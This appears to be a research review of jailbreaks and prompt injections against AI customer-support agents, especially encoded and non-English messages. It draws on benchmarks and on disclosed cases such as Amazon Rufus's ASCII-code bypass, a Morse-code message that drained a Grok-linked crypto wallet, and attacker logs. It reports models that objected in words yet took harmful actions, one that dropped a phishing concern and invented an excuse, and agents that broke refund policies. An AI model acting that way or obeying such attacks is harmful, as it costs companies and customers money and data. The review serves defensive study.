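| Obeying | The agent follows a harmless encoded instruction | Graves |
| Overcoming a trained refusal | The agent gives harmful help | Franco |
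| Breaking a policy rule | The agent pays a late refund | None of these studies |

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) distinguishes filters that can't read encoded text from those that can read it but let it through anyway. Adding a decoding step would help only with the first problem.

Encoded replies also complicate privacy tests. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) describes a model that replied in Base64 when asked for a person's taxpayer number. The reply didn't reveal the number, but none of five automated judges assessed it correctly. One invented a decoded number, and another assumed the reply contained the real number but decided that encoding it didn't count as disclosure. Decoding the reply before scoring it, as Maple and colleagues do, would avoid both mistakes.

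For refunds, the useful comparison is between encoded demands and the same demands in plain English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent wrongly pays 4% of late refund demands in plain English. If it can decode 90% of encoded demands and treats those the same way, it pays 3.6% of them (0.90 × 4%), so encoding slightly hurts the attacker. Now suppose the shop adds a filter that blocks half of the plain demands but can't decode the encoded ones. The plain rate falls to 2% while the encoded rate stays at 3.6%. Encoding now helps the attacker, even though the agent is no more likely to pay a late demand that it can read.

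## Experiments on simulated support agents

Few experiments have tested encoded or non-English attacks on a support agent that must follow company rules. The closest is Zhang's benchmark from December 2025, which includes encoded and mixed-language messages from customers who want refunds, fee waivers or other people's data. Other researchers have tested agents with tools and a written policy, or agents that work in several languages, but have rarely combined the two.

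### Zhang's customer-service benchmark

Zhang wrote system prompts for ten kinds of support agent, including an airline's, a bank's and a hotel's. Each agent received ten attack messages, two for each of five techniques. Five models played the agents, producing 500 replies in total. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far the agent agreed to the request. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

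To compare the techniques, Zhang used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* + technique + domain + model + judge

Here *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds, *β* is a baseline, and each of the other terms raises or lowers the probability. Zhang then calculated how often attacks would succeed if every message used the same technique and the mix of domains, models and judges stayed the same. Every technique appears equally often in every domain, so the adjustment probably barely changed the figures.

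| Technique | What the message does | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into pieces for the agent to join | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds a meaningless string, a link or a command | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims authority or gives the agent a new role | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Uses a code, emoji or odd spacing | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the agent to forget its rules | 10.2% |

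Obfuscation did no better than role play and less than half as well as payload splitting. But the benchmark has no unencoded versions of the requests for comparison, so it can't show whether encoding them helped. Some of the messages also hide very little. In one, the sender uses Base64 to ask a healthcare agent for a patient's file, then repeats the request in English.

The benchmark provides even less evidence about the effect of language. Zhang counts mixed-language messages as payload splitting. In one message to the hotel, the customer splits a request to waive a fee into three pieces and writes one of them in French. Zhang gives a single success rate for the whole technique, which doesn't show whether the French made any difference.

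Each technique has only 20 messages, so one message that worked on every model would add five percentage points to the technique's success rate. Payload splitting leads obfuscation by the equivalent of about three such messages, and a different set of 20 could easily change the order.

Success rates varied more by domain than by technique. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline and 28% against the hotel. The rate was between 13% and 17% for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics retailer, and between 2% and 6% for the housing site, the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace. Rates by model ranged from 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, with GPT-5 at 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14.0% and GPT-4o at 8.5%.

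These differences don't necessarily mean that airlines have worse agents, because each domain has its own messages and system prompt. Many of the healthcare messages ask for patients' records, which providers train models to protect. One of the airline messages asks the agent to waive a fare difference, which no safety training forbids. Only the online store's system prompt tells the agent not to carry out encoded instructions.

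A success in this benchmark also doesn't show that the attack would get a wrongful refund. The agents had no tools, and Zhang scored only their first reply. A reply gets a 4 if the agent agrees but says it lacks the authority or access to do what the customer asks. Most of the system prompts tell the agent to follow company policy without stating the policy, so the benchmark can't test a rule such as a 30-day limit. The prompts also tell most of the agents to be agreeable or friendly and to reply very briefly, which may make them more likely to agree.

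Claude Opus 4.1, one of the judges, sometimes refused to score a reply because the customer's message contained a code. The main text says that Zhang filled in the missing scores by hand, but the appendix says that those replies were left out of the analysis. In the appendix's example of such a reply, the agent had refused the request. If most of the missing replies were refusals and were left out, the true success rate for obfuscation is below 12.3%.

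### Agents with tools and a written policy

To find out whether an agent breaks a stated rule, some researchers have built on τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark set in an airline and an online shop. One model plays the customer and another plays the support agent, which has a written policy and tools that change a simulated database. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, went through the 50 airline tasks and found 20 in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. They ran each task four times per attack and counted a success only if the agent took the forbidden action. GPT-4o played both parts in these runs:

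| What the customer does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Asks without any strategy | 42.5% |
| Uses DAN, a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% |
| Tells the agent to override its instructions | 47.5% |
| Keeps repeating the request | 47.5% |
| Appeals to the agent's sympathy | 50.0% |
| Plans a false story around the policy | 70.0% |

The customer without a strategy serves as the control. Telling the agent to override its instructions raised the success rate by only five points, or four runs out of 80, which could be luck. The jailbreak had a lower success rate than the control. The false story raised the rate by 27.5 points. For example, a customer whose ticket can't be cancelled might claim to have bought insurance, and encoding that lie would not help the customer.

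The models that planned these stories could read the airline's whole policy. Real customers often can too, since companies publish their refund and cancellation terms. Customers can also start a new chat and try again. Over four attempts, the customer without a strategy succeeded at least once in 12 of the 20 tasks, and the customer with a false story succeeded in 17.

For the online shop, Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before taking certain actions. GPT-4o never broke this rule when the customer used no strategy, and broke it in 2.5% of runs when the customer told a false story. Qwen2.5-70B broke it in 18.3% and 31.7% of runs, respectively. GPT-4o may have done better here than at the airline because the rule gave it a definite step to carry out, whatever story the customer told.

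The models in that study are now old. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in an online shop with 33 tools. The written policy explicitly forbids what each dishonest customer wants, such as moving a gift card's balance to a new email address without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and couldn't see the policy. The table shows how often each agent failed when the customer had no set strategy, when they adapted a prepared story to the agent's replies, and when they first made an unrelated honest request.

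| Model | No set strategy | Prepared story | Story after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |

These rates overstate how often the agents did something forbidden. Some customers gave up and asked for something the policy allows, and an agent that refused this also counted as failing. Still, even the best of these models had trouble with a customer who argued in plain language.

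On average, the honest request raised the failure rate from 39% to 56%. The extra length of the conversation doesn't explain the increase. For Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate was 57.2% with the honest request and 39.9% in conversations of similar length without it. A comparison of English with Swahili on such an agent should therefore keep the earlier part of the conversation the same.

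Hashemi Rad and colleagues also gave the agents similar requests from honest customers and combined the two results into one score:

score = average of *r* × *c*

For each attack, *r* is 1 if the agent refuses and handles the case safely, and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the share of matching honest requests that the agent completes. Claude Opus 4.8 refused safely in 71.1% of attacks and scored 66.4%, so it usually completed the honest requests that resembled the attacks it refused.

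*FraudBench* (2026) tests whether a dishonest caller can get a banking agent to do something unsafe. The correct response may be to pass the case to a person or leave a fraud control in place.

### Attacks on agents in several languages

The attacks on these shop and airline agents use persuasion rather than encoding or translation. In studies that do change the language, most requests are for something harmful or illegal, so they test the agent's trained refusals more than whether it follows company rules.

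In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 400 tasks from a security benchmark for agents into 11 languages and ran every version three times on an agent built on GPT-5-mini. Attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages, a gap of 14.6 points. With the older model Qwen-2, the gap was 8.8 points.

When the researchers translated the messages back into English before the agent saw them, the rate in the other languages fell only to 40.4%. They attribute the remaining gap to weaker reasoning across languages. But the agent was reading English by then, so the two translations more likely caused the gap by changing the wording. The paper is also inconsistent about what was translated. In one passage the researchers say they left the adversarial prompts unchanged, and in another they describe direct translations of English jailbreaks.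 If the attack text stayed in English, the experiment tested messages in a mixture of languages.

A much larger study found that the system prompt mattered more than the language for most models. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter, in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. It also varied the pressure on the models, for example by adding that a superior wanted the job done, and ran 194,400 trials. Models took a harmful action in 2.8% of trials when the system prompt told them to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.6% when those instructions were removed.

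With the ethical instructions in place, 14 of the 30 models did more harm in Hindi than in English, 4 did less and 12 did the same, mostly because they did none in either language. Results in Portuguese were similar, while Spanish and Mandarin showed no clear difference from English. Some models did much worse than average. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, took the harmful action in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests from Portuguese, and people did not systematically check the translations, so errors in them may account for part of the differences.

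In 8.6% of the cases in which a model made a substantial tool call, it refused or objected in its text reply but took the harmful action anyway. The true figure may be lower, because a person who checked a sample agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's classifications in this category.

Longer conversations don't consistently favor attackers who avoid English. In *Helpful to a Fault* by Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), a model played a malicious user who could try up to ten plans to get an agent to complete a harmful task, with up to ten messages per plan. The researchers estimated how likely each new plan was to succeed once the earlier ones had failed, and compared six languages with English on three models. The risk was clearly higher than in English in three of the 18 comparisons, clearly lower in two, and not clearly different in the other 13.

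The higher risks were all with Gemini 3 Flash, in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu, which Talokar and colleagues think was mainly because it used the tools imperfectly in those languages. But on simpler, harmless tasks, all three models scored between about 70% and 79% in every language, so they hadn't generally lost the ability to use tools.

Government researchers have tested for fraud and leaks of personal data, which matter more to a shop. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Commission. The project dates from July 2025, according to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages,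 including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, or the task was easy to carry out in an unsafe way.

The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. Overall, the agents were slightly safer in English, but this was true only of the larger model. The institutes ran each task once, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. Failing to complete a harmless task could also count as unsafe, and in English the agents failed about 30% of these tasks, so the low scores partly reflect agents that couldn't do the job.

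The exercise also showed that model judges can be unreliable in this kind of test. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges tended to be too lenient, whereas Maple and colleagues found that judges of jailbreaks more often labeled safe replies unsafe.

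These four studies suggest that changing the language helps attackers against some agents and not others. None covers Zulu or Igbo, where translated harmful requests had some of their largest effects. None tests whether an agent that enforces a refund rule in English would break it in another language.

### Honest customers in other languages

A dishonest customer can choose the language of the conversation, but the company chooses the language of the policy, the tools and the database. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of these choices separately. They adapted a later version of τ-bench to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, and tested three models with honest simulated customers.

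| What is in the other language | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, policy and database | 51% |

The figure for tool descriptions covers only two of the models, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. But changing only the language of the conversation, which is all a customer can change, hardly affected the agents. A customer who writes to an English-language shop in Thai therefore probably won't confuse the agent much. These customers weren't trying to break the rules, so the results don't show whether the agent would refuse a forbidden refund as reliably in Thai.

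When everything was translated, agents completed 58% of tasks in Mandarin but only 45% in Thai. Qwen3-235B's best domain in English was the online shop, where it completed 59% of tasks, but it averaged 25% there in the five other languages. A company that picks a model based on English results could therefore choose one that serves its Thai customers badly.

The simulated customers may not write like real ones. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, criticises the five-language version for relying on machine translation, which makes the conversations unnatural. Native speakers who checked 1,004 pieces of translated text for Nguyen and colleagues found only four errors that could change the correct action or result, but awkward phrasing could still have made some tasks harder than they would be with a real Thai customer.

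## Documented bypasses of deployed assistants

Encoded text has bypassed the safeguards of at least one widely used shopping assistant, Amazon's Rufus. In 2024, researchers at 0Din, Mozilla's programme to reward people who find flaws in AI systems, found that Rufus would answer some harmful requests if the user replaced the letters with numbers. 0Din disclosed the flaw publicly on 10 February 2025 in *Amazon Rufus Guardrail Jailbreak via ASCII Integer Encoding*.

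### The number code that Rufus could read

The researchers wrote their requests in ASCII, a standard table that gives each letter a number. Mozilla's *The 0Din Discovery That Strengthened Amazon’s AI Shopping* explains that Rufus's filters would normally block such requests but did not recognise them when they were written as numbers. The model behind the filters could still read them.

Both the filters, which Mozilla blames, and the model's trained refusals failed. The filters let the harmful request through, but the model then read and answered it. Safety training that didn't cover number codes would explain why the model didn't refuse, but readers can't check this because 0Din doesn't identify the model.

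0Din reported the flaw to Amazon in September 2024. According to 0Din's *Ødin Secures the Future of AI Shopping*, Amazon updated its filters to detect number codes and tightened its checks for attempts to give Rufus a new role. It made these changes worldwide and improved its internal testing. The tighter checks on role changes suggest that encoding alone wasn't always enough.

0Din rated the flaw a "significant risk", the level it uses for content that is dangerous but not highly restricted, such as instructions for making recreational drugs. It called the flaw both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Both labels fit if Amazon had told Rufus to talk only about shopping.

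Neither 0Din nor Mozilla gives a success rate or the number of failed attempts. In place of a plain-text control, Mozilla states that Rufus would normally block these requests, but no published results support this. The people who found the flaw also described the repair, and they don't mention a retest. They report no case of anyone using the flaw to cause harm. Rufus gave out information but didn't change an order or pay anyone, so the case provides little evidence about refund rules.

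### Other reports on Rufus

The security company Tenable told Amazon about a separate jailbreak on 20 August 2024, a few weeks before 0Din's report. Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* describes getting Rufus to reveal its system prompt and some of Amazon's internal business guidelines, and to explain how a teenager could buy alcohol. Tenable says "simple prompts" were enough to get the alcohol advice. If so, attackers didn't need a number code to get past Rufus's safeguards that autumn, at least for milder kinds of harm.

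Amazon told Tenable that it had already found the problem itself. Tenable wrote that the flaw remained unfixed after several updates to Rufus and could be exploited in new ways. Tenable's account and 0Din's praise for Amazon's quick response may both be true, because a filter that detects number codes stops that kind of attack but not harmful requests in ordinary English.

By 2026, people were also using Rufus as a free general-purpose chatbot. The Tom's Hardware article *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes a March post on X that showed Rufus correctly answering a technical question about robotics. The reporters then got Rufus to compare two types of processor on their first try. Rufus began to answer a question about an AI bubble but stopped partway, and their other attempts failed.

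Successful attacks are hard to count when the rule is as vague as "stick to shopping". A reader pointed out, for example, that comparing processors is reasonable for a shopping assistant. The article describes only messages in plain English, so it doesn't show whether Amazon's fix for number codes still works.

Rufus has also changed a great deal since 2024. Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. The company says more than 250 million customers used it in 2025, and that it sends different questions to different models, including Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova. Two people who test it a month apart, or ask different kinds of questions, may therefore be testing different models.

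The assistant now tracks parcels, explains refunds and helps customers cancel or return orders. A message that got past its safeguards today could in principle do more damage than in 2024, depending on what Amazon's order system lets the assistant do. None of the reports describes the assistant changing an order when it shouldn't have.

### A Morse code message that moved money

In May 2026, an encoded message caused a large financial loss involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a program that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X. Neither is a support agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on. The translation was an order to transfer tokens, and Bankrbot then reportedly sent 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok.

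*AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The recipient reportedly sold them soon afterwards. According to the AI Incident Database, linked funds were "later returned or converted", so the final loss is unclear.

Translating Morse code is an ordinary, harmless task. Bankrbot moved the money because it treated Grok's translation as an order from the wallet's owner. A shop could create a similar weakness by having one model translate customers' messages and a second program obey any instruction in the translation.

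The encoding may have mattered little. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the wallet had gained wider transfer permissions before the attack. Its reporters couldn't examine the original message, which had been deleted, and say it may have contained other formatting tricks. Without a plain-English version for comparison, it's impossible to tell whether Grok would have passed on the same order unencoded.

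### The missing non-English case

Searches in English, and one in Spanish, found no well-sourced case in which a non-English message bypassed the safeguards of a named company's customer-facing support agent. The closest case involves Jingjai, an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits for employees at the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. Jingjai is supposed to give facts and make no recommendations, but in a security test it answered a request in Thai by naming specific stocks as the best ones to buy.

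*Jingjai*, a case study from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, describes a test in which the security company Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques in four forms of language: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters. This produced 1,276 test cases, or 319 for each form.

Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English, but the case study gives no rates. If the success rate were about 10%, for example, a difference of up to about five percentage points could easily be due to chance with 319 cases per language. Attacks in Latin letters succeeded less often, which Vulcan attributes to Jingjai not fully understanding them, but one such message got Jingjai to start describing how it prepares its replies and retrieves information.

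The stock tip broke a rule about the assistant's job, whereas most multilingual experiments test requests for something harmful. The Thai request also disguised the question as a playful writing task. The case study doesn't include the result of Vulcan's attempt at the same request in English, so the disguise may have mattered more than the language.

In a public exercise in Singapore in January 2026, more than 80 experts used English and regional languages to try to get AI applications to leak data, according to the IMDA, the government agency that ran the exercise. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that one application refused to give hints about a secret password when asked in English but revealed the password when asked in Khmer. The two requests were also worded differently, and the Khmer one posed as a language lesson. An IMDA official acknowledged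 that the team couldn't say exactly what caused the difference.

### Why such cases may go unreported

If a support agent wrongly pays a refund, the payment looks like any other in the shop's records. The customer has no reason to report it, so someone at the shop has to compare the refund with the purchase date to notice the mistake. To learn that the customer talked the agent into it, someone also has to read the conversation, which is harder if it was in Swahili and nobody on the staff speaks the language.

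Many companies also keep their test results private. Singapore's Changi Airport had its public chatbot, AskMax, tested with about 27,000 adversarial messages. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes the method in detail, including a scale for scoring the chatbot's replies, but gives no success rates. According to the paper, there was no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations. Publishing a failure rate would invite bad publicity and give readers nothing to compare it with.

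Researchers who publish their findings often leave out the company's name. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a researcher who earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots, but it doesn't name the companies.

Other reports are hard to find because they aren't in English. In November 2026, a Czech news site described a demonstration in which the Spanish researcher Chema Alonso got a comics shop's chatbot to write computer code. Brejlová's article, *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, doesn't name the shop. An English search for attacks on chatbots could easily miss this article, and probably reports in Thai, Hindi or Portuguese too.

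Successful attacks in other languages may also be rare. A customer who can get a refund with a convincing story in English has no need to translate it. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that translation is harmless, and it doesn't suggest that such attacks are common.

### Cases that used ordinary language

Better-known attacks on company chatbots used neither a code nor a foreign language. In 2023, users got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to recommend a Tesla, which the consultancy Paradigma Digital uses as an example of prompt injection. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD disabled its chatbot after it swore and criticized the company. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes this to a system update, so the incident was at least partly a malfunction.

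Two cases from 2025 revealed weaknesses in the software around the model. Researchers at Cybernews found that a single message to Lenovo's support chatbot could expose session cookies, the small files that keep support staff logged in. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, reports that Lenovo fixed the flaw and that there was no sign of criminals using it. The train operator Eurostar ran its chatbot's safety check on only the latest message in a conversation, so a tester was able to alter earlier messages and get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, says that the attack exposed no other customer's data.

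In April 2026, the security company Blue41 described an indirect injection against the assistant of bunq, an online bank. In a controlled demonstration, text in the description of a €0.02 payment made the assistant show the recipient a fake request from the bank (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*). In November, the security company Quarkslab reported that an unnamed client's support assistant had revealed internal documents and details of its tools when asked to answer in a different format (El Yadini, 2026, *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*).

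In the Eurostar attack, the chatbot's check skipped earlier messages, so the attacker could write them in plain English instead of encoding them. At bunq, the filter could read the payment description but did not flag it because the text resembled normal transaction data. The filter did flag a cruder version of the attack. A step that decodes Base64 or number codes would not have helped either company.

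The table brings all these cases together. A dash means that the reports describe no repair.

| Case | Kind of input | Safeguard that failed | Actual harm | Repair | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Ordinary text | Company's instructions | Embarrassment | — | Users |
| DPD, January 2024 | Ordinary text | Limits on tone, after an update | Damage to reputation | Chatbot disabled | News media |
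| Rufus, 2024 | Mostly undisclosed, some simple requests | Refusals and limits on topics | None reported | Still open when Tenable wrote | Tenable |
| Rufus, February 2025 | Number code | Input filter and refusals | None reported | Filters and role checks updated | 0Din |
| Lenovo, August 2025 | Ordinary text | Checks on the agent's output | None found | Fixed | Cybernews |
| Eurostar, December 2025 | Altered earlier messages | Check on the latest message only | No customer data exposed | Fixed before publication | Pen Test Partners |
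| Rufus, March 2026 | Plain English | Limits on topics | None reported | — | X user and Tom's Hardware |
| bunq, April 2026 | Text in a payment description | Filter on retrieved data | None, controlled demonstration | Fix tested with the bank | Blue41 |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Morse code | Control over who could order a transfer | Tokens worth $150,000–200,000 | — | News media |
| Jingjai, 2026 | Thai | Rule against recommendations | None, security test | — | Vulcan |
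| Quarkslab's client, November 2026 | Ordinary text asking for another format | Instructions in the system prompt | None, tested before launch | Output filter recommended | Quarkslab |

Only two of the eleven cases involve a code, and only one depends on a language other than English. None shows a support agent paying a refund that the company's rules forbade.

### How much a case report can prove

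A single case can prove that a safeguard failed in a real product, which experiments on simulated agents can't do because they don't include the company's actual filters and software. The Rufus case shows that a large company with plenty of money for security had deployed a filter that number codes could defeat.

It can't show how often an attack works. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

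1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 attempts. If a researcher publishes only the successful attempt, readers can't tell this attack from one that works every time.

El Yadini's account is more informative because it includes the failures. Quarkslab made more than 200 attempts, and the first 130 leaked nothing. Some of the failed attempts used disguised requests, but El Yadini doesn't say how many or how they were disguised. The assistant never revealed its system prompt. For the article, El Yadini built a similar assistant with GPT-4.1 mini in place of the client's unknown model, and warns that this copy can't show the original success rates.

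mldangelo, a developer who works on the testing tool Promptfoo, argued that most of the Eurostar findings weren't vulnerabilities. The chatbot had no access to bookings or accounts, so getting past its filter gave the attacker nothing valuable. Some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway, and the tester had run unwanted code only in his own chat window. The developer would have taken the findings more seriously if the attack had read another customer's data, changed a booking or issued a refund.

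In City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, a Eurostar spokesperson said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. The testers, from the security company Pen Test Partners, accepted that they hadn't exposed other customers' data and were more worried about what would happen if Eurostar gave the chatbot access to accounts. The test showed no serious harm, but a company that plans to let its chatbot handle refunds or bookings needs to know beforehand that its filter checks only one message.

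Most people who report these cases earn money from security. Tenable, Blue41, Vulcan, Quarkslab and Pen Test Partners all sell security products or services, and a dramatic finding is good advertising. Promptfoo is a security tool too, so the critic of the Eurostar report also works in the business. Reporters therefore have a reason to choose their most striking examples and to describe possible harm at length when no actual harm occurred. Their findings may still be accurate, and several of the affected companies confirmed the flaws.

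Pen Test Partners first reported flaws in Eurostar's chatbot to the company on 11 June 2025 and got no answer. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the testers reached the head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. By then Eurostar had outsourced its reporting system and had no record of the original message. At one point it suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, more than six months after its first report. Ross Donald, who tested the chatbot, wondered how many other reports had been lost in the same way.

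Donald also said he didn't know whether Eurostar had fixed every issue. At bunq, the people who found the flaw helped check the fix, which is better evidence that it works. But even a successful retest covers only the attack the researchers already know, as Tenable found when Rufus remained vulnerable after several updates.

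## What attack logs, competitions and incident counts show

Case reports can't show how often attackers disguise their messages, because people publish the cases they find interesting. In larger collections, disguised text appears in about 5% of the attacks from a group of published test sets and about two-thirds of those from a competition. Investigators who read real criminals' prompts found no sophisticated encoding. None of these collections consists of messages to customer-service chatbots.

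### A competition against a defended email assistant

The highest figure comes from a public contest to manipulate a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the contestants' submissions. Contestants wrote emails containing instructions meant to make the assistant send a message it shouldn't. Several defenses protected the assistant, including classifiers that looked for injected instructions and a model that judged whether an email was an attack. Contestants could revise failed attempts and try again.

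Damianakis and Psounis compared a random sample of 4,000 attack templates from the competition with 4,663 from 13 published benchmarks. A template is an attack text with the specific request removed. The table shows how many templates used each class of technique in their classification, PIAtlas.

| Class | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Imitating a trusted source, such as a system message | 35.3% | 75.6% |
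| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Role play and invented scenarios | 13.6% | 4.3% |

Contestants also combined more techniques. Only 4% of their templates used a single class, compared with 38% in the benchmarks.

The model that labeled the templates applied the obfuscation label slightly too often. After correcting for this with a sample labeled by a person, Damianakis and Psounis put the shares at 4.6% and 63.2%. The difference is still between 53 and 64 percentage points, so labeling errors can't explain it.

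The choice of texts may explain some of the difference. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, none of which used obfuscation. Without them, the benchmarks' obfuscated share rises to about 9%. The competition sample over-represents submissions that got the assistant to call its email function. If disguise helped them do that, 69% is too high for the competition as a whole. Contestants also submitted many near-copies of their own attacks, so a few persistent people could account for a large part of the total.

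Disguise may have been popular without working well. Only 1.4% of the competition's 148,514 distinct submissions achieved their goal.

### How much of this was encoding or translation

The 69% covers every technique in the obfuscation class, including rewording a request, splitting it into pieces and writing it as program code, so it is not the share of messages in Base64 or a foreign language. Program code seems a natural choice for someone trying to make an assistant use its email tool.

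Damianakis and Psounis report shares for the class as a whole, not for encoding or language switching separately, so these two techniques could make up most of the 69% or very little of it. Other researchers could count them using the released labels for every template, but the result would be rough because the model and the person chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of the texts they both labeled, compared with 87% for the broader classes.

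Translation is especially hard to measure with this data because English is overrepresented in the public datasets. The labeling model also received each template without the attacker's request, so it may have missed attacks in which only the request was in another language.

The benchmark figures show a gap in how developers test agents. In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of tests for agents with tools, only four templates count as obfuscated, because they contain a tool's inputs written as data. An agent could therefore do well on both without receiving a message in Base64 or Swahili.

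### Prompts recovered from real attackers

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor log what their users type. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by researchers at the security company Cisco Talos, analyses logs and other files that attackers left behind. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

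Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were attacking, or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find flaws. Some split a risky job across several sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. One wrote into the tool's permanent memory that all targets had been approved in advance, so the attacker didn't have to repeat the claim in every conversation.

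In one conversation, a model warned a bulk emailer that the messages were close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up to the company named in them. The emailer replied that the recipients were former users. After that one reply, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. A customer who lies to the lamp shop about a delivery date uses much the same method, but the shop has an order record to check.

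Some of the attackers wrote in Turkish, Portuguese or Chinese, apparently because they spoke those languages. In one typical Turkish prompt, the attacker asks the model to find out why a login service is returning an error. Cisco Talos treated the choice of language as a clue to who the attackers were and didn't describe it as a way around safeguards.

The report doesn't give the number of logs or attackers studied, so it can't provide a rate. It also covers only people careless enough to leave their prompts behind, some of whom may have been legitimate security testers.

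Some of the apparent disagreement between the logs and the competition also comes from the definition of obfuscation. "No sophisticated encoding" doesn't rule out other kinds of obfuscation. One group used neutral verbs instead of aggressive ones in its instructions to avoid refusals, and PIAtlas counts euphemisms as obfuscation.

The attackers were also using coding agents and general chat models, mostly for hacking. Security professionals do the same work legally, so a claim of permission can make a dangerous request look acceptable. A customer can likewise claim that a manager approved a late refund, but a support agent may have no way to accept that claim.

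### Instructions planted on web pages

Criminals use codes and other languages in some settings. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines instructions that attackers had planted on web pages for AI systems to read. The team identified 22 techniques for building and hiding these instructions, including several layers of encoding, invisible characters and the use of more than one language.

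Intelligibberish's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked in the Wild* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that 85.2% of observed attacks used social engineering and 37.8% of cases placed the instructions in plainly visible text. These figures are second-hand, and the summary gives no separate share for encoding or for languages other than English.

Planting an instruction is also much easier than getting a system to follow it. In one case, a scam page contained hidden instructions for an automated reviewer to approve its advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real ad-checking system. A support agent that reads only its own company's help pages would never encounter such text, but one that reads customer reviews could.

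### Thirteen disclosed incidents

Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 well-known prompt injections disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Obfuscation appeared in one of them, or two if you include a documented variant:

- In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer put an encoded command in a PDF and got Claude, which was operating a computer, to decode it. The text also claimed that the computer was only a test environment.
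- In August 2025, a researcher attacked the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with a plain instruction in a comment in some program code. A variant used invisible characters.

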